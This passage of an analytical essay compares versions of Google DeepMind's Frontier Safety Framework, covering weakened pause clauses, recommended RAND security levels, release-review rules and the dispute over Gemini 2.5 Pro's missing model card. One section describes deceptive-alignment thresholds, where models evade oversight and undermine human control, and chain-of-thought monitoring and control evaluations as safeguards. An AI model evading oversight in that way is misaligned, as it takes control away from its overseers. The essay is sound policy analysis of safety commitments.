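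The pause clause is much weaker than before. If Google judges that readily available mitigations may not be sufficient, the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold until Google can apply adequate ones. In version 1.0, Google said it "would" pause or implement additional protocols to keep models from reaching a CCL or going into service unprotected. Version 2.0 drops both "would" and that purpose, so it allows a response plan with no pause and no substitute for one, even when Google thinks its safeguards are inadequate.

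One part of the rewriting makes sense, because it matches each response to the situation it suits best. Version 1.0 let Google respond to late safeguards with more precise tests, however close the model was to the CCL. Version 2.0 mentions extra tests for models that "remain quite distant from a CCL" and a hold for models whose risks Google can't readily mitigate. The clause would have been stronger than the original if both of the new sentences had used "will".

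The word "may" leaves Google free to neither delay a model's release nor halt its training when the model is near a CCL. Google may have wanted to avoid promising a pause before it knew what the danger would look like, since some models might need only a delayed release and others a halt in training. But it could have promised to do one or the other without specifying which.

The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which now covered twelve policies, did not reflect the difference. It still listed Google among the eight companies with conditions for halting deployment and the seven with conditions for halting development. It defined these conditions as "commitments" to stop if dangerous capabilities arrive before appropriate mitigations. It also listed Google among nine companies that specify evaluation frequency, which it defined as "concrete timelines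 outlining when and how often evaluations must be performed". The deployment listing seems fair, because version 2.0 requires a governance body's approval before general release of a model at a misuse CCL. But by METR's definitions, Google should not have been listed for halting development or evaluation frequency, because version 2.0 makes the hold on development optional and gives the evaluation frequency only as "regularly".

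### Security levels for the whole field

Version 1.0 did not specify which safeguards went with which CCL, and Shah and colleagues called that mapping a high priority in 2024. Version 2.0 provides the mapping for security. It uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher numbers mean stronger protection against theft of a model's weights.

| Misuse CCL in version 2.0 | Recommended level |
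|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | RAND 2 |
| Much cheaper cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | RAND 2 |
| Significant help with high-impact cyberattacks | RAND 2 |
| Substantial acceleration of AI development | RAND 3 |
| Full automation of AI research and development at competitive cost | RAND 4 |

These entries are much more informative than an undefined promise of "appropriate" security. They also let critics dispute specific choices, as Mowshowitz did. He thought any model worth deploying should have at least level 2 security, and any model at a CCL at least level 3. Version 1.0 gives him some support, because Google estimated there that its own level 1, one step above standard industry practice, was about RAND level 3. Google chose level 2 for biological weapons because it thinks the poorly resourced attackers who would benefit most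 from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. It chose level 2 for cyberattacks too, arguing that defences may also improve and that stricter security would slow innovation.

However, Google only recommends these levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and does not promise to apply any of them itself. It could build a model that fully automates AI research and protect it at level 2 while sincerely recommending level 4 to everyone, itself included. That would look hypocritical, but it would not contradict the recommendation. Forms of the word "recommend" appear more than a dozen times in version 2.0 and never in version 1.0.

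Google partly ties the recommendations to its own conduct in one sentence, which says that most response plans will centre on the mitigations it goes on to describe, including security. If Google regularly ignored its recommended levels, it would have trouble reconciling that with "most". But a critic could not use the sentence to show that a particular model needed a particular level, because that model's plan might be one of the exceptions.

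Google also loosened the levels in other ways. Security only has to be "generally aligned with" the RAND level, by which Google means RAND's principles rather than the concrete measures in the same report. This choice is defensible because RAND had warned that those measures were not a complete standard, but it makes compliance harder to check. Google may also adjust a level if a model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

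Google also says that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended minimum. This is plausible given Google's experience defending its systems, but it is a prediction, and Google does not promise to maintain that level of security.

### Making adoption depend on other companies

Google makes recommendations because it considers security a collective-action problem, in which one company's effort achieves much less if the others don't join in. Suppose, for example, that three companies each have a model that can automate AI research, and each has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If Google alone cuts its risk to 2%, that chance is still 1 − (0.98 × 0.8²), or about 37%. If all three companies make the same cut, it falls to about 6%.

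Google is therefore right that coordinated security is worth far more than security at one company. But in this example Google's effort alone still lowers the total risk by more than 11 percentage points. The argument is weakest when Google is ahead of its rivals, which is also when its choices matter most. If Google is the only company with such a model, its own security lowers the risk from 20% to 2%.

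Google DeepMind drew a much broader exit clause from this argument. The passage starts with "certain mitigations" whose value falls if others don't apply them, and describes these as recommendations for the industry. The same sentence then widens to "the protocols described in this Framework", whose adoption by Google "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Those protocols include the tests, the response plans and the review before release, so on a literal reading Google could cite its competitors' behaviour to depart from any of them.

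"The protocols" could also be read more narrowly, as only the mitigations Google has just been discussing. That reading fits the collective action argument better, because testing its own models and having a council review releases can be useful to Google even if its rivals do neither. But the text doesn't state this limit.

Google also doesn't say how many companies would have to fall short for the clause to apply, how similar their protocols should be, or who inside Google would make the comparison. Nor does it offer to tell the public if it stops following a protocol for this reason. The phrase "may depend" leaves open whether Google will ever use the clause to lower its standards, but an outsider who found Google skipping a step could not rule out that it was relying on the clause.

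Early readers disagreed about this passage. Mowshowitz welcomed the idea that everyone needs to take part, because he saw frontier safety as a game in which all the companies win if they cooperate. The same lines worried a commenter on his review, who asked whether he had missed language in the Seoul commitments that lets companies abandon their promises if others do worse. If there was none, he wondered whether a policy with such a disclaimer could count as fulfilling a commitment at all. He would have been content with a non-binding plan if Google had labelled it as one.

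The commenter was evidently Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The same account soon announced a report card on the companies' policies, and The Midas Project (2025) published its *Seoul Commitment Tracker* that month. No company scored higher than Anthropic's B−. The Midas Project credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing specific serious risks, but found all the companies' risk thresholds vague.

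The Seoul text contains no exception for companies whose rivals do worse. However, it allows approaches to evolve, and most of the required contents of a framework are processes that a company intends to follow. Google published such a framework, so it has a fair claim to have met the basic requirement. Johnston's objection is stronger against Google's Seoul promise to stop altogether if it could not reduce a model's risks far enough, because that promise did not depend on what competitors did. A framework in which the hold is optional and everything may depend on others carries out that promise poorly.

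The disclaimer covers Google's adoption of "the protocols described in this Framework". Google could therefore use it to answer a critic who quoted version 2.0, but it does not cancel the promise in the Seoul commitments, which are a separate document.

### What became firmer

The biggest improvement is in the rules for releasing a model. When a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google "will" apply a three-step process. It first develops safeguards and a safety case, which considers how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. A governance body then reviews the safety case, and general availability deployment takes place "only after" that body finds it adequate for each CCL the model has reached. After release, Google "will" update the safety case as red-teaming and new threat research reveal more, and it "may" update the safeguards.

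Version 1.0 also used "only after", but in a list of possible safeguards that Google had not tied to any CCL. In version 2.0, Google said it had taken the process from that list because it was "worth applying to all CCLs". This turned the process into a rule with a definite trigger. Google would clearly violate the framework if it made a model at a misuse CCL generally available before the review, unless it relied on the clause about other companies.

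Version 2.0 dropped some of version 1.0's detail. The robustness target in version 1.0 was meant to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance, so an outsider who saw the target and the results could have checked the decision. In version 2.0, a body inside Google decides whether the safety case is adequate. Mowshowitz also noticed that version 2.0 mentions only red-teaming done after deployment. Google could still do some beforehand, since the safety case draws on "assurance evaluations", but the framework no longer specifically says so.

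The rule also covers only general availability, which Google defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. The old wording was simply "deployment". Google now requires the process at the CCL, whereas the vaguer promise in version 1.0 to apply "appropriate mitigations" took effect earlier, at the alert threshold. The new rule is narrower and starts later, but that seems a good trade for a rule people can apply, because the old promise was too vague to enforce.

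Version 2.0 also names councils involved in decisions, whereas version 1.0 named none. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan "will be reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework gives three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council "will periodically review" how Google implements the framework.

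This lets journalists, regulators and Google's own staff ask more precisely which council approved the plan, and when. The words "such as" and "and/or" allow Google to use only one of the three councils, or another body altogether, but somebody has to approve the plan. All three councils are internal, and Google doesn't set out what they should look for. The strength of the arrangement depends on whether a council can refuse approval. In its report to the OECD, Google wrote that decisions of the Responsibility and Safety Council "inform releases", which sounds more like advice than a veto. The release rule in version 2.0 is firmer, since general availability has to wait if the finding is unfavourable.

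One complaint in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* was that version 1.0 did not mention publishing results or even announcing that a model had reached a threshold. At the time, Google was "exploring" internal policies on alerting outside bodies. Version 2.0 addresses the complaint with a new disclosure clause. If Google assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". This may include details of the model, test results and mitigation plans.

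Version 2.0's aim to tell the government is better than version 1.0's exploration of whether to tell anyone, but the trigger is narrower. In version 1.0, Google's example of when it might alert others was a model reaching an evaluation threshold, which happens before the model is dangerous. Under version 2.0, the model has to reach the CCL, and Google has to conclude that the risk is both material and unmitigated. Even then, Google aims to share information only where doing so "will facilitate the development of safe AI". The word "unmitigated" excludes risks that Google has gone on to mitigate, although Mowshowitz praised the clause for covering them. Google therefore might not tell the government about a model that has reached a CCL if it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

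### Deceptive models and what "AI developers should" do

Version 1.0 listed AI systems that act against people as a topic for future work. Version 2.0 adds a section on deceptive alignment, which Google defines as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". It sets two CCLs for this risk. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. For this level, Google proposes automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At the higher level, such monitoring no longer suffices, and Google's table lists the mitigation as "future work".

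The wording here is softer than in the section on misuse. Google writes that automated monitoring "may be applied" to models at the lower level. For the safety cases, Google stops using "we" and writes that "AI developers should" develop them and test the safeguards in control evaluations, which check whether monitoring would catch a model that was really trying to misbehave. That includes Google, but only as advice to the whole profession, which Google could agree with and still be slow to follow.

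In version 2.0, Google also writes that the effectiveness of safeguards "should be reviewed periodically" but doesn't say who should do the review. The phrase "we will" appears five times, down from nine in the shorter version 1.0. Three of those five uses are about revising the framework or its disclosure process.

Google had more excuse to be cautious about deception than about misuse. It expressed no view on how likely deceptive alignment was, and the methods for dealing with it were new. Version 1.0 had no protocol for this risk, so even advice is an improvement. Shah and Farquhar, who both worked on the framework, say Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a document.

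The gap at the higher CCL is more troubling. Mowshowitz thought it acceptable, even commendable, for Google to admit that it did not know what to do, as long as it would halt until it found out. Version 2.0 does not promise to halt. If a model reached that level, the only relevant clause would be the one under which a response plan "may involve" a hold.

He concluded overall that version 2.0 was a definite step forward, with much still to do. Shah and Farquhar go further and write that it "substantially strengthened the framework", mainly because it made clearer which mitigations Google would expect at each level of danger. Both judgements are reasonable as assessments of the plan's quality, since version 2.0 gave far more detail than version 1.0 about what Google thought a dangerous model needed. But Google's commitments improved mostly on releases and internal approvals, and Google was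 less accountable if it tested late or continued training.

### The test case under version 2.0

An eightfold rise in effective compute no longer makes the model in the test case overdue for testing. Google would still be testing "regularly" if it had tested the last model recently and planned to test this one soon. Such a large rise could indicate an exceptional increase in capabilities, but Google only "intends" to test for those and could disagree about what is exceptional.

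When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which a governance body has to approve. The approval requirement is a clear promise that was not in version 1.0, and Google would break it if no governance body saw the plan.

If a model in training reaches the cyber Critical Capability Level, for instance by cutting the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth, version 2.0 recommends security at RAND level 2. If Google hasn't finished that security work, it can continue training without contradicting the framework, because the security level is only a recommendation and pausing is optional. Under version 1.0, continuing would at least have gone against the stated purpose of the pause clause.

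Google can't, however, make the model generally available until a governance body finds the safety case adequate. The body could decide that the half-finished safeguards are good enough, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. Google could still offer the model to a restricted group without this approval. If Google judged the remaining risk to be material and unmitigated, it would aim to tell the authorities.

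The rival's product matters much more than it did under version 1.0. If the rival's model is widely available and has not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, Google may lower the recommended security level for its own. The rival's weaker safeguards also give Google grounds to invoke the clause on other companies' protocols. That clause, if read literally, could excuse Google even from the review before release, the one step in this scenario that would otherwise delay the launch. The rival's product does not affect whether Google's model has reached the CCL, because Google measures the reduction in cost against 2024 AI tools, which predate the rival's model.

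## March to August 2025: the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of the framework, Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Critics said Google had broken its safety promises, and in August about 60 British politicians made the same accusation in an open letter. This was the first public attempt to hold Google to its promises while version 2.0 was in force. The critics hardly relied on the framework, because version 2.0 contains no promise to publish test results and its firmest rule did not apply to the release.

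### Five weeks of waiting for test results

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quoted a Google DeepMind spokesperson who told them on 2 April that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said that Google had already run safety tests, and that it releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes the model card with the production version. But a few days earlier Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

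Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It mentioned the framework's tests in one bullet point, which gave no results and did not mention alert thresholds. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He thought that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model. Doshi's account fits the second explanation better. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

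Google published detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had not reached any CCL but had reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", the CCL for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL itself "in the next few months". Version 2.0 did not require Google to tell the public about the alert, and nobody outside the company could have worked it out because the thresholds are internal.

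Google's pages don't show whether it finished the framework tests before releasing the model. In the April card, Google wrote that a range of evaluations "were held prior to release" and listed the framework's tests among them. By 9 May it had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the framework's tests into a separate sentence, which reads "we perform testing" and gives no date. This may be routine editing, but the spokesperson didn't mention framework tests on 2 April either, only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations".

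Late testing would not have broken version 2.0, in which Google only intends to test "regularly". Google also had an argument that the timing mattered little, writing in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. The safety buffer is meant for this situation, and it was sufficient here because Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold but not the CCL. In the card, Google wrote that below the threshold "we can assume" that models developed before the next tests will not reach the CCL. In the later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it used the more accurate wording for a forecast, writing only that they are "unlikely" to.

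Between April and 9 May, Google removed another sentence from the model card, a promise that reports on dangerous capabilities "will be published at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The one "coming soon" was presumably the results of 28 April. Google had firmly committed to the regular reports its critics wanted, but had done so in a document it could easily edit.

### How "general availability" left the release outside the rule

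The firmest rule in version 2.0, the safety case review before release, covers only "general availability deployment" of models at a misuse CCL. Google DeepMind defines such deployment in a footnote as "public deployments intended for production use" without "significant user or use restrictions".

The rule did not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google found that the model had reached no CCL. Even if it had reached one, Google could have argued that the March release was not general availability. The release was public, but whether it had significant restrictions is debatable, since Kahn and Nolan reported some limits on what users could do in Google's developer tools, while the ordinary app was open to everyone. Google could still have relied on the words "intended for production use" alone, because it had called the release an experiment and an outsider can't easily prove what Google intends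 a release for.

Google's wording supports this reading. It called the model "experimental" in March and "preview" in April, and in May it renamed the March version "Experimental (03-25)". In both the April and May cards, it promised a technical report after the 2.5 series "is made generally available", so it evidently thought that hadn't happened yet. A model can also stay experimental permanently. Google DeepMind notes on its *Model cards* page that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". If such a model had reached a misuse CCL, the release rule would never have applied to it.

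Developers find flaws by giving a model to selected testers, and a safety case may need evidence from those tests, so there is good reason to exempt these early releases. The words about restrictions already do so. The words about production use add to the exemption only models that are open to anyone but that Google regards as unfinished. In a case like March 2025, the people exposed to the model, and the people who could misuse it, would be largely the same as after a full launch.

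### What the response plan amounted to

Under version 2.0, Google's analysis after an alert "will inform the formulation and application of a response plan". In the May model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that it was "putting in place a response plan", which "includes testing models more frequently and accelerating mitigations". It didn't describe the mitigations or name the council that had approved the plan, although version 2.0 requires approval.

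With the plan in place, Google continued to release new versions. For the 6 May release, it repeated some of its cyber tests and concluded that the model had still not reached the CCL. On a benchmark of hacking skills, the March version had solved 21 of 48 challenges and the May version solved 22. Both solved four of the 12 hard challenges, which Google sets at the level of an experienced security professional. Carrying on was therefore reasonable, and version 2.0 of the framework said only that a plan "may involve" a hold.

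By August the plan had produced some results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a version of the model that spends longer on reasoning, reported that Google had "deployed mitigations" for the cyber CCL and was still testing at a higher frequency. Google had published cyber results for versions dated 25 March, 6 May and 5 June, and for Deep Think on 1 August. If the tests kept pace with those dates, the gaps were about 42, 30 and 57 days, all well within the three months that Google had aimed for in version 1.0. At least for cyber, it could easily have kept the schedule it deleted. But without a schedule, "more frequently" has no baseline, and Google could have made the same statement if it had tested half as often.

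Google was more careful with Deep Think than it had been in March. SecurityBrief quoted the company as saying it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations", with a release to trusted testers first. The tests then set off an alert for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons CCL, and Google could not rule out that the model had reached it. The release rule doesn't mention uncertain cases, but Google followed the procedure anyway, adding safeguards, writing a safety case, and having its Responsibility and Safety Council review the case before launch.

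In the Deep Think card, Google also wrote that its security already matched RAND level 2, "the level required" for this CCL under the framework. Version 2.0 only *recommends* that level. Whoever wrote the card seems to have treated the recommendation as binding, which suggests Google's practice was stricter than its wording. A critic could quote the sentence if Google later fell short, though Google could answer that the framework never called the level required.

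### Why critics relied on other promises

The only disclosure clause in version 2.0 applies to models that have reached a CCL, so Google could have kept every test result for Gemini 2.5 Pro secret without contradicting the framework. Critics who wanted to show that Google had broken a promise had to look at its agreements with governments. Nolan and Kahn list the main ones it may have broken.

| Promise | What Google agreed to make public | When |
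|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Reports on major public releases that go beyond the state of the art, including safety evaluations | For each such release, with no deadline in days |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | No date |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | How it carries out its safety assessments, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit | No date |
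| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "How, if at all," governments and other outsiders help to assess risks | No date |

The White House pledge is the most useful to critics of the missing model card because it calls for a report on each release. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals, so it would have struggled to argue that the model was not advanced enough to count. But the quoted wording sets no deadline, so Google could still say that a report published 22 or 34 days later covered that release. This reading seems strained, since people need safety information when they start using a model, though OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool that year.

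### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They come from more than ten parties and include members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, both signed. PauseAI's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' apparent violations, and that it had picked Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

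The signatories accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII" of the Seoul commitments, and called this "a troubling breach of trust". They objected that Google had published no safety report with the release and had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They also rejected Doshi's explanation, writing that the "experimental" label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". They asked Google to define deployment to include any publicly accessible model, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say who outside the company had tested each model and when. They did not cite the Frontier Safety Framework.

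A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" as part of development (also reported in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). This answers a charge of not testing, but the main complaint was that Google had not told the public about the tests.

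Google gave TIME some of the missing information. It had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the institute received it only after the release on 25 March. The institute's testing was therefore "part of our development process", as the spokesperson put it, only if the March release was an experiment rather than a deployment. The dispute over the missing model card depends on the same distinction.

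The letter is weakest on the missing report. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul promises covers outsiders' involvement, not Google's own test results. A separate Seoul promise of public transparency does cover those results, but it has no deadline. The signatories also wrote that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month after the release. That describes the 16 April card, but by 28 April Google had published 17 pages with specific evaluations. Nolan notes that a longer report seems to have followed in late June.

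The letter is much stronger on outside testers. In the May card, Google acknowledged that third parties had tested the model for weapons risks, but wrote that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". It didn't name the testers or say what they had found, and it left a direct question about the UK institute unanswered for five months. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain how governments are involved, though Google could say that the promise had no deadline and that it had now explained. The late access is a lesser problem, because the companies agreed in Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model but to involve independent evaluators only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to Google.

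The signatories had good reason to say that Google had not honoured the Seoul commitments as an ordinary reader would understand them, but the wording was loose enough for Google to deny a breach. Much of the disagreement was about whether a model that hundreds of millions of people could use had been deployed. In ordinary English it plainly had, but under version 2.0 Google could answer that the model was not yet generally available. Twenty-four days after the letter, Google published version 3.0, in which the release rule covers "external deployments" rather than general availability. Nothing on record shows that the letter prompted the change.

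## September 2025: version 3.0 ties testing to releases and drops the pause clause

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, less than eight months after version 2.0. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it Google's "most comprehensive approach yet" to severe risks. They highlighted a new CCL for harmful manipulation, more protection against models that speed up AI research, and a fuller account of how Google assesses risk. News reports covered the same additions. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) described the update as a way to "strengthen oversight" of powerful systems, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* led with the new protections and the wider oversight of models used inside Google.

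The announcement does not mention that Google removed both the sentence about putting development or deployment on hold and the clause that made its adoption of the framework depend on other companies. Omitting the second change is odd, because dropping that clause was an improvement. Version 3.0 has a "Past Updates and Changes" heading, but Google lists only the dates of the two earlier versions under it.

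| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Google tests | "intend to evaluate" the most powerful models "regularly" | "We conduct a risk assessment" for a new model's first external deployment and after a material gain | Firmer |
| Safeguards fall short | the response plan "may involve" a hold | no hold; a model "will be deemed" acceptable "if, for example," conditions hold | Mixed |
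| Approval of response plans | "will be reviewed and approved" by governance bodies | no approval | Weaker |
| Release at a misuse CCL | general availability "only after" a review | external deployments "only after" a review | Wider |
| Large-scale internal use | no rule | "only after" a review, for models at an AI research CCL | New |
| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Weaker |
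| Other companies' conduct | adoption of the protocols "may depend" on it | rivals' safeguards count when Google judges a model's added risk | Narrower, but easier to use |
| Reviewing body | three councils named as examples | "the appropriate governance function" | Vaguer |
| Deceptive models | developers "should" write safety cases | "illustrative only" | Weaker |
| Next revision | no fixed interval | "at least once a year" | Firmer |

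### Testing at the point of release

Under version 3.0, Google assesses the risk of each new frontier model for its first external deployment, including with early warning evaluations. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Tying testing to releases makes the commitment much easier to check, because a release has a public date, while "regularly" sets no deadline. When Google launches a new model, a journalist can ask whether it did a risk assessment for that model, and the answer is yes or no. The duty also covers every new frontier model, whereas the old intention covered only the "most powerful" ones.

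Outsiders know when Google must carry out an assessment, but Google does not promise in the framework to publish the results, so they have to take its word that it did the assessment.

The plain present tense has its own weakness here, because English speakers use it for habits, which can have occasional exceptions. Someone who says "I cycle to work" hasn't lied if they take the bus one morning. Google could try to excuse a single missed assessment in the same way, but the excuse would be weak under this wording because each model has only one first deployment.

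A more practical problem is that Google writes that it assesses a model "for" its first external deployment, which does not clearly require it to finish the assessment before release. It also writes that it conducts "aspects" of the assessment both before and after deployment. The sentence therefore would not have settled the question about Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose framework tests may or may not have been complete when Google released it. The release rule still gives Google a strong reason to test first, because if it released a model untested and later found that the model had already reached a misuse CCL, it would have deployed that model without the required review, even if it did not know at the time.

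Google also decides several of the terms alone. It doesn't define "frontier" in version 3.0, and it decides whether a gain is "meaningful" or "material" by running its own general benchmarks, which cover things like coding and reasoning. It also doesn't state which earlier model it compares a new version with. Suppose Google releases ten updates, each 3% better than the last on some measure of capability. If it compares each update with the one before, it may never find a material gain, although the tenth is about 34% better than the model it assessed. Google says it reassesses because a change may have undermined its earlier justification for accepting the risk. That suggests it compares a new version with the last one it assessed, which would detect the cumulative gain, but the text isn't explicit.

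Anthropic's policy, as quoted in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had dealt with both points. It compares a model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, and it counts a model as "notably more capable" after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google could have kept its new release trigger and added numbers like these.

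Under an exception in brackets, the steps of the assessment also "do not need to be repeated where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". This makes sense for a minor update, but Google doesn't limit the exception to updates, so it could also rely on tests of an older model when it releases a new one. It had already reasoned this way about Gemini 2.5, writing that its tests of Gemini 2.0 made it unlikely that the newer model had reached a CCL.

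Tying the duty to releases leaves some changes uncovered. This sentence does not require testing a model that stays in training for a year without an external deployment, although a thief could steal its weights at any point in that year. It also does not require retesting a deployed model that becomes more capable because people build better tools around it, since the model itself is not a new version. Google does write that it conducts parts of its assessment "at various moments" during development, but that phrase, like "regularly", gives no schedule.

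The new trigger also makes the alert threshold harder to set. The threshold is still meant to show when a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment, but that assessment may now come with the next big release, and Google has to set the threshold before it knows how large that model will be. In the earlier example, the CCL was at 600 units of effective compute and a sixfold interval put the threshold at 100. If Google's next model had ten times the compute of the last one, and Google tested nothing in between, the threshold would have to be at 60.

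### Acceptance criteria replace the pause clause

Version 2.0 gave extra tests and a pause as two examples of what a response plan might contain. Google DeepMind kept the example of extra tests in version 3.0 but deleted the pause, which that version does not mention anywhere.

Instead, Google sets out "risk acceptance criteria". A model that reaches a misuse CCL "will be deemed" acceptable, both to release and to keep developing, "if, for example" Google has assessed that its deployment mitigations have brought the risk down to an appropriate level and has applied adequate security to the weights. Two similar conditions apply to models that reach a CCL for machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning models that could greatly accelerate AI progress.

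Despite the firm verb "will be deemed", the wording commits Google only to accepting a model when the conditions hold. It would need the words "only if" to commit Google to rejecting a model when they don't. "For example" makes this explicit, because it means there are other grounds for acceptance that Google hasn't listed.

Other parts of the text support a stricter reading. Google writes that the condition on deployment mitigations "is required only for external deployment", and a footnote refers to the mitigations that "will be required" to make a risk acceptable. The word "required" implies that Google can't simply skip the condition. Google probably meant the criteria as real conditions and added "for example" to keep some flexibility. But if a critic accused Google of ignoring a condition, Google could reply that it had labelled the list as examples.

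Even the listed conditions have alternatives built in. On security, Google can do one of the following:

- apply the level it recommends for that CCL;
- "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for instance because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities;
- decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Version 3.0 improves on version 2.0 by including the recommended levels, previously only advice to the field, among the tests that Google applies to its own models. But the phrase "otherwise assess" removes most of the benefit, because it lets Google use a lower level whenever it judges that level adequate. Google doesn't have to publish that judgement or compare the lower level with the recommended one.

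The firmest criterion covers models that have not reached a CCL. Google "will" deem them acceptable for both development and deployment, without the earlier "for example". This clearly allows Google to proceed with a model that has crossed an alert threshold but not reached the CCL. Under version 2.0, a response plan could include a hold from the alert threshold onwards. Google had not used a hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had crossed an alert threshold without reaching the CCL, so version 3.0 brought the text closer to Google's practice.

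### Whether a bar on release is enough

Deleting the pause clause removed very little that anyone could have enforced. The words "may involve" left Google free to pause or not, and it has the same choice without them. But a Google employee who wants to delay a model can no longer cite the clause, and readers no longer have Google's acknowledgement that pausing is an option.

Dropping the pause clause hardly matters for releases. Version 3.0 still says a model at a CCL can be released "only after" a review, and that rule now covers more kinds of release. Even without a pause clause, the company has to hold back a model until its safeguards pass review.

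The two differ on further development. Google states that deployment mitigations are not required for it, so unfinished misuse safeguards never delay training. That is reasonable for misuse, since outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it. Security guards against theft, and it is the only condition in the misuse criteria that applies to both development and release. On the stricter reading, version 3.0 therefore contains a reason to stop training. If Google judged its own security inadequate and could not justify an open release, the model would not be acceptable for further development, though Google never writes that it would then stop.

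*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a one-sentence commitment by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. If G42 can't achieve the deployment safeguards a model needs, it must restrict deployment, and if it can't achieve the necessary security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". This has the same structure as Google's criteria but states the consequence much more clearly.

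METR nevertheless listed Google among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, quoting the acceptance criteria as evidence for both. The deployment listing is fair, but the development listing is generous because METR defines these conditions as "commitments to halt", and Google committed only to accepting models that pass. METR's excerpt also leaves out Google's statement that deployment mitigations are not required for further development, so anyone who read only the excerpt would think both conditions applied to training.

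Barring a model's release is a poor substitute for a pause when the danger comes from the company's own use of the model. If a model can do the work of a team of AI researchers, a developer that never releases it can still use it to build a more powerful one quickly. Flynn and colleagues gave this as the reason for extending safety case reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models at the ML R&D CCLs. This is the first rule in any version of the framework that makes Google wait before using its own model internally. But Google doesn't define "large scale", and its main testing trigger is an external release, so it could start using a new model heavily in-house before it has to check whether the model has reached one of these CCLs. It may notice anyway, because it says it may use evidence about its own research progress as well as tests.

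### Rivals' safeguards become part of the risk assessment

Version 3.0 removes the broad exit clause in version 2.0. Google DeepMind still argues that certain mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, but version 3.0 does not make the company's adoption of the framework conditional on whether they do.

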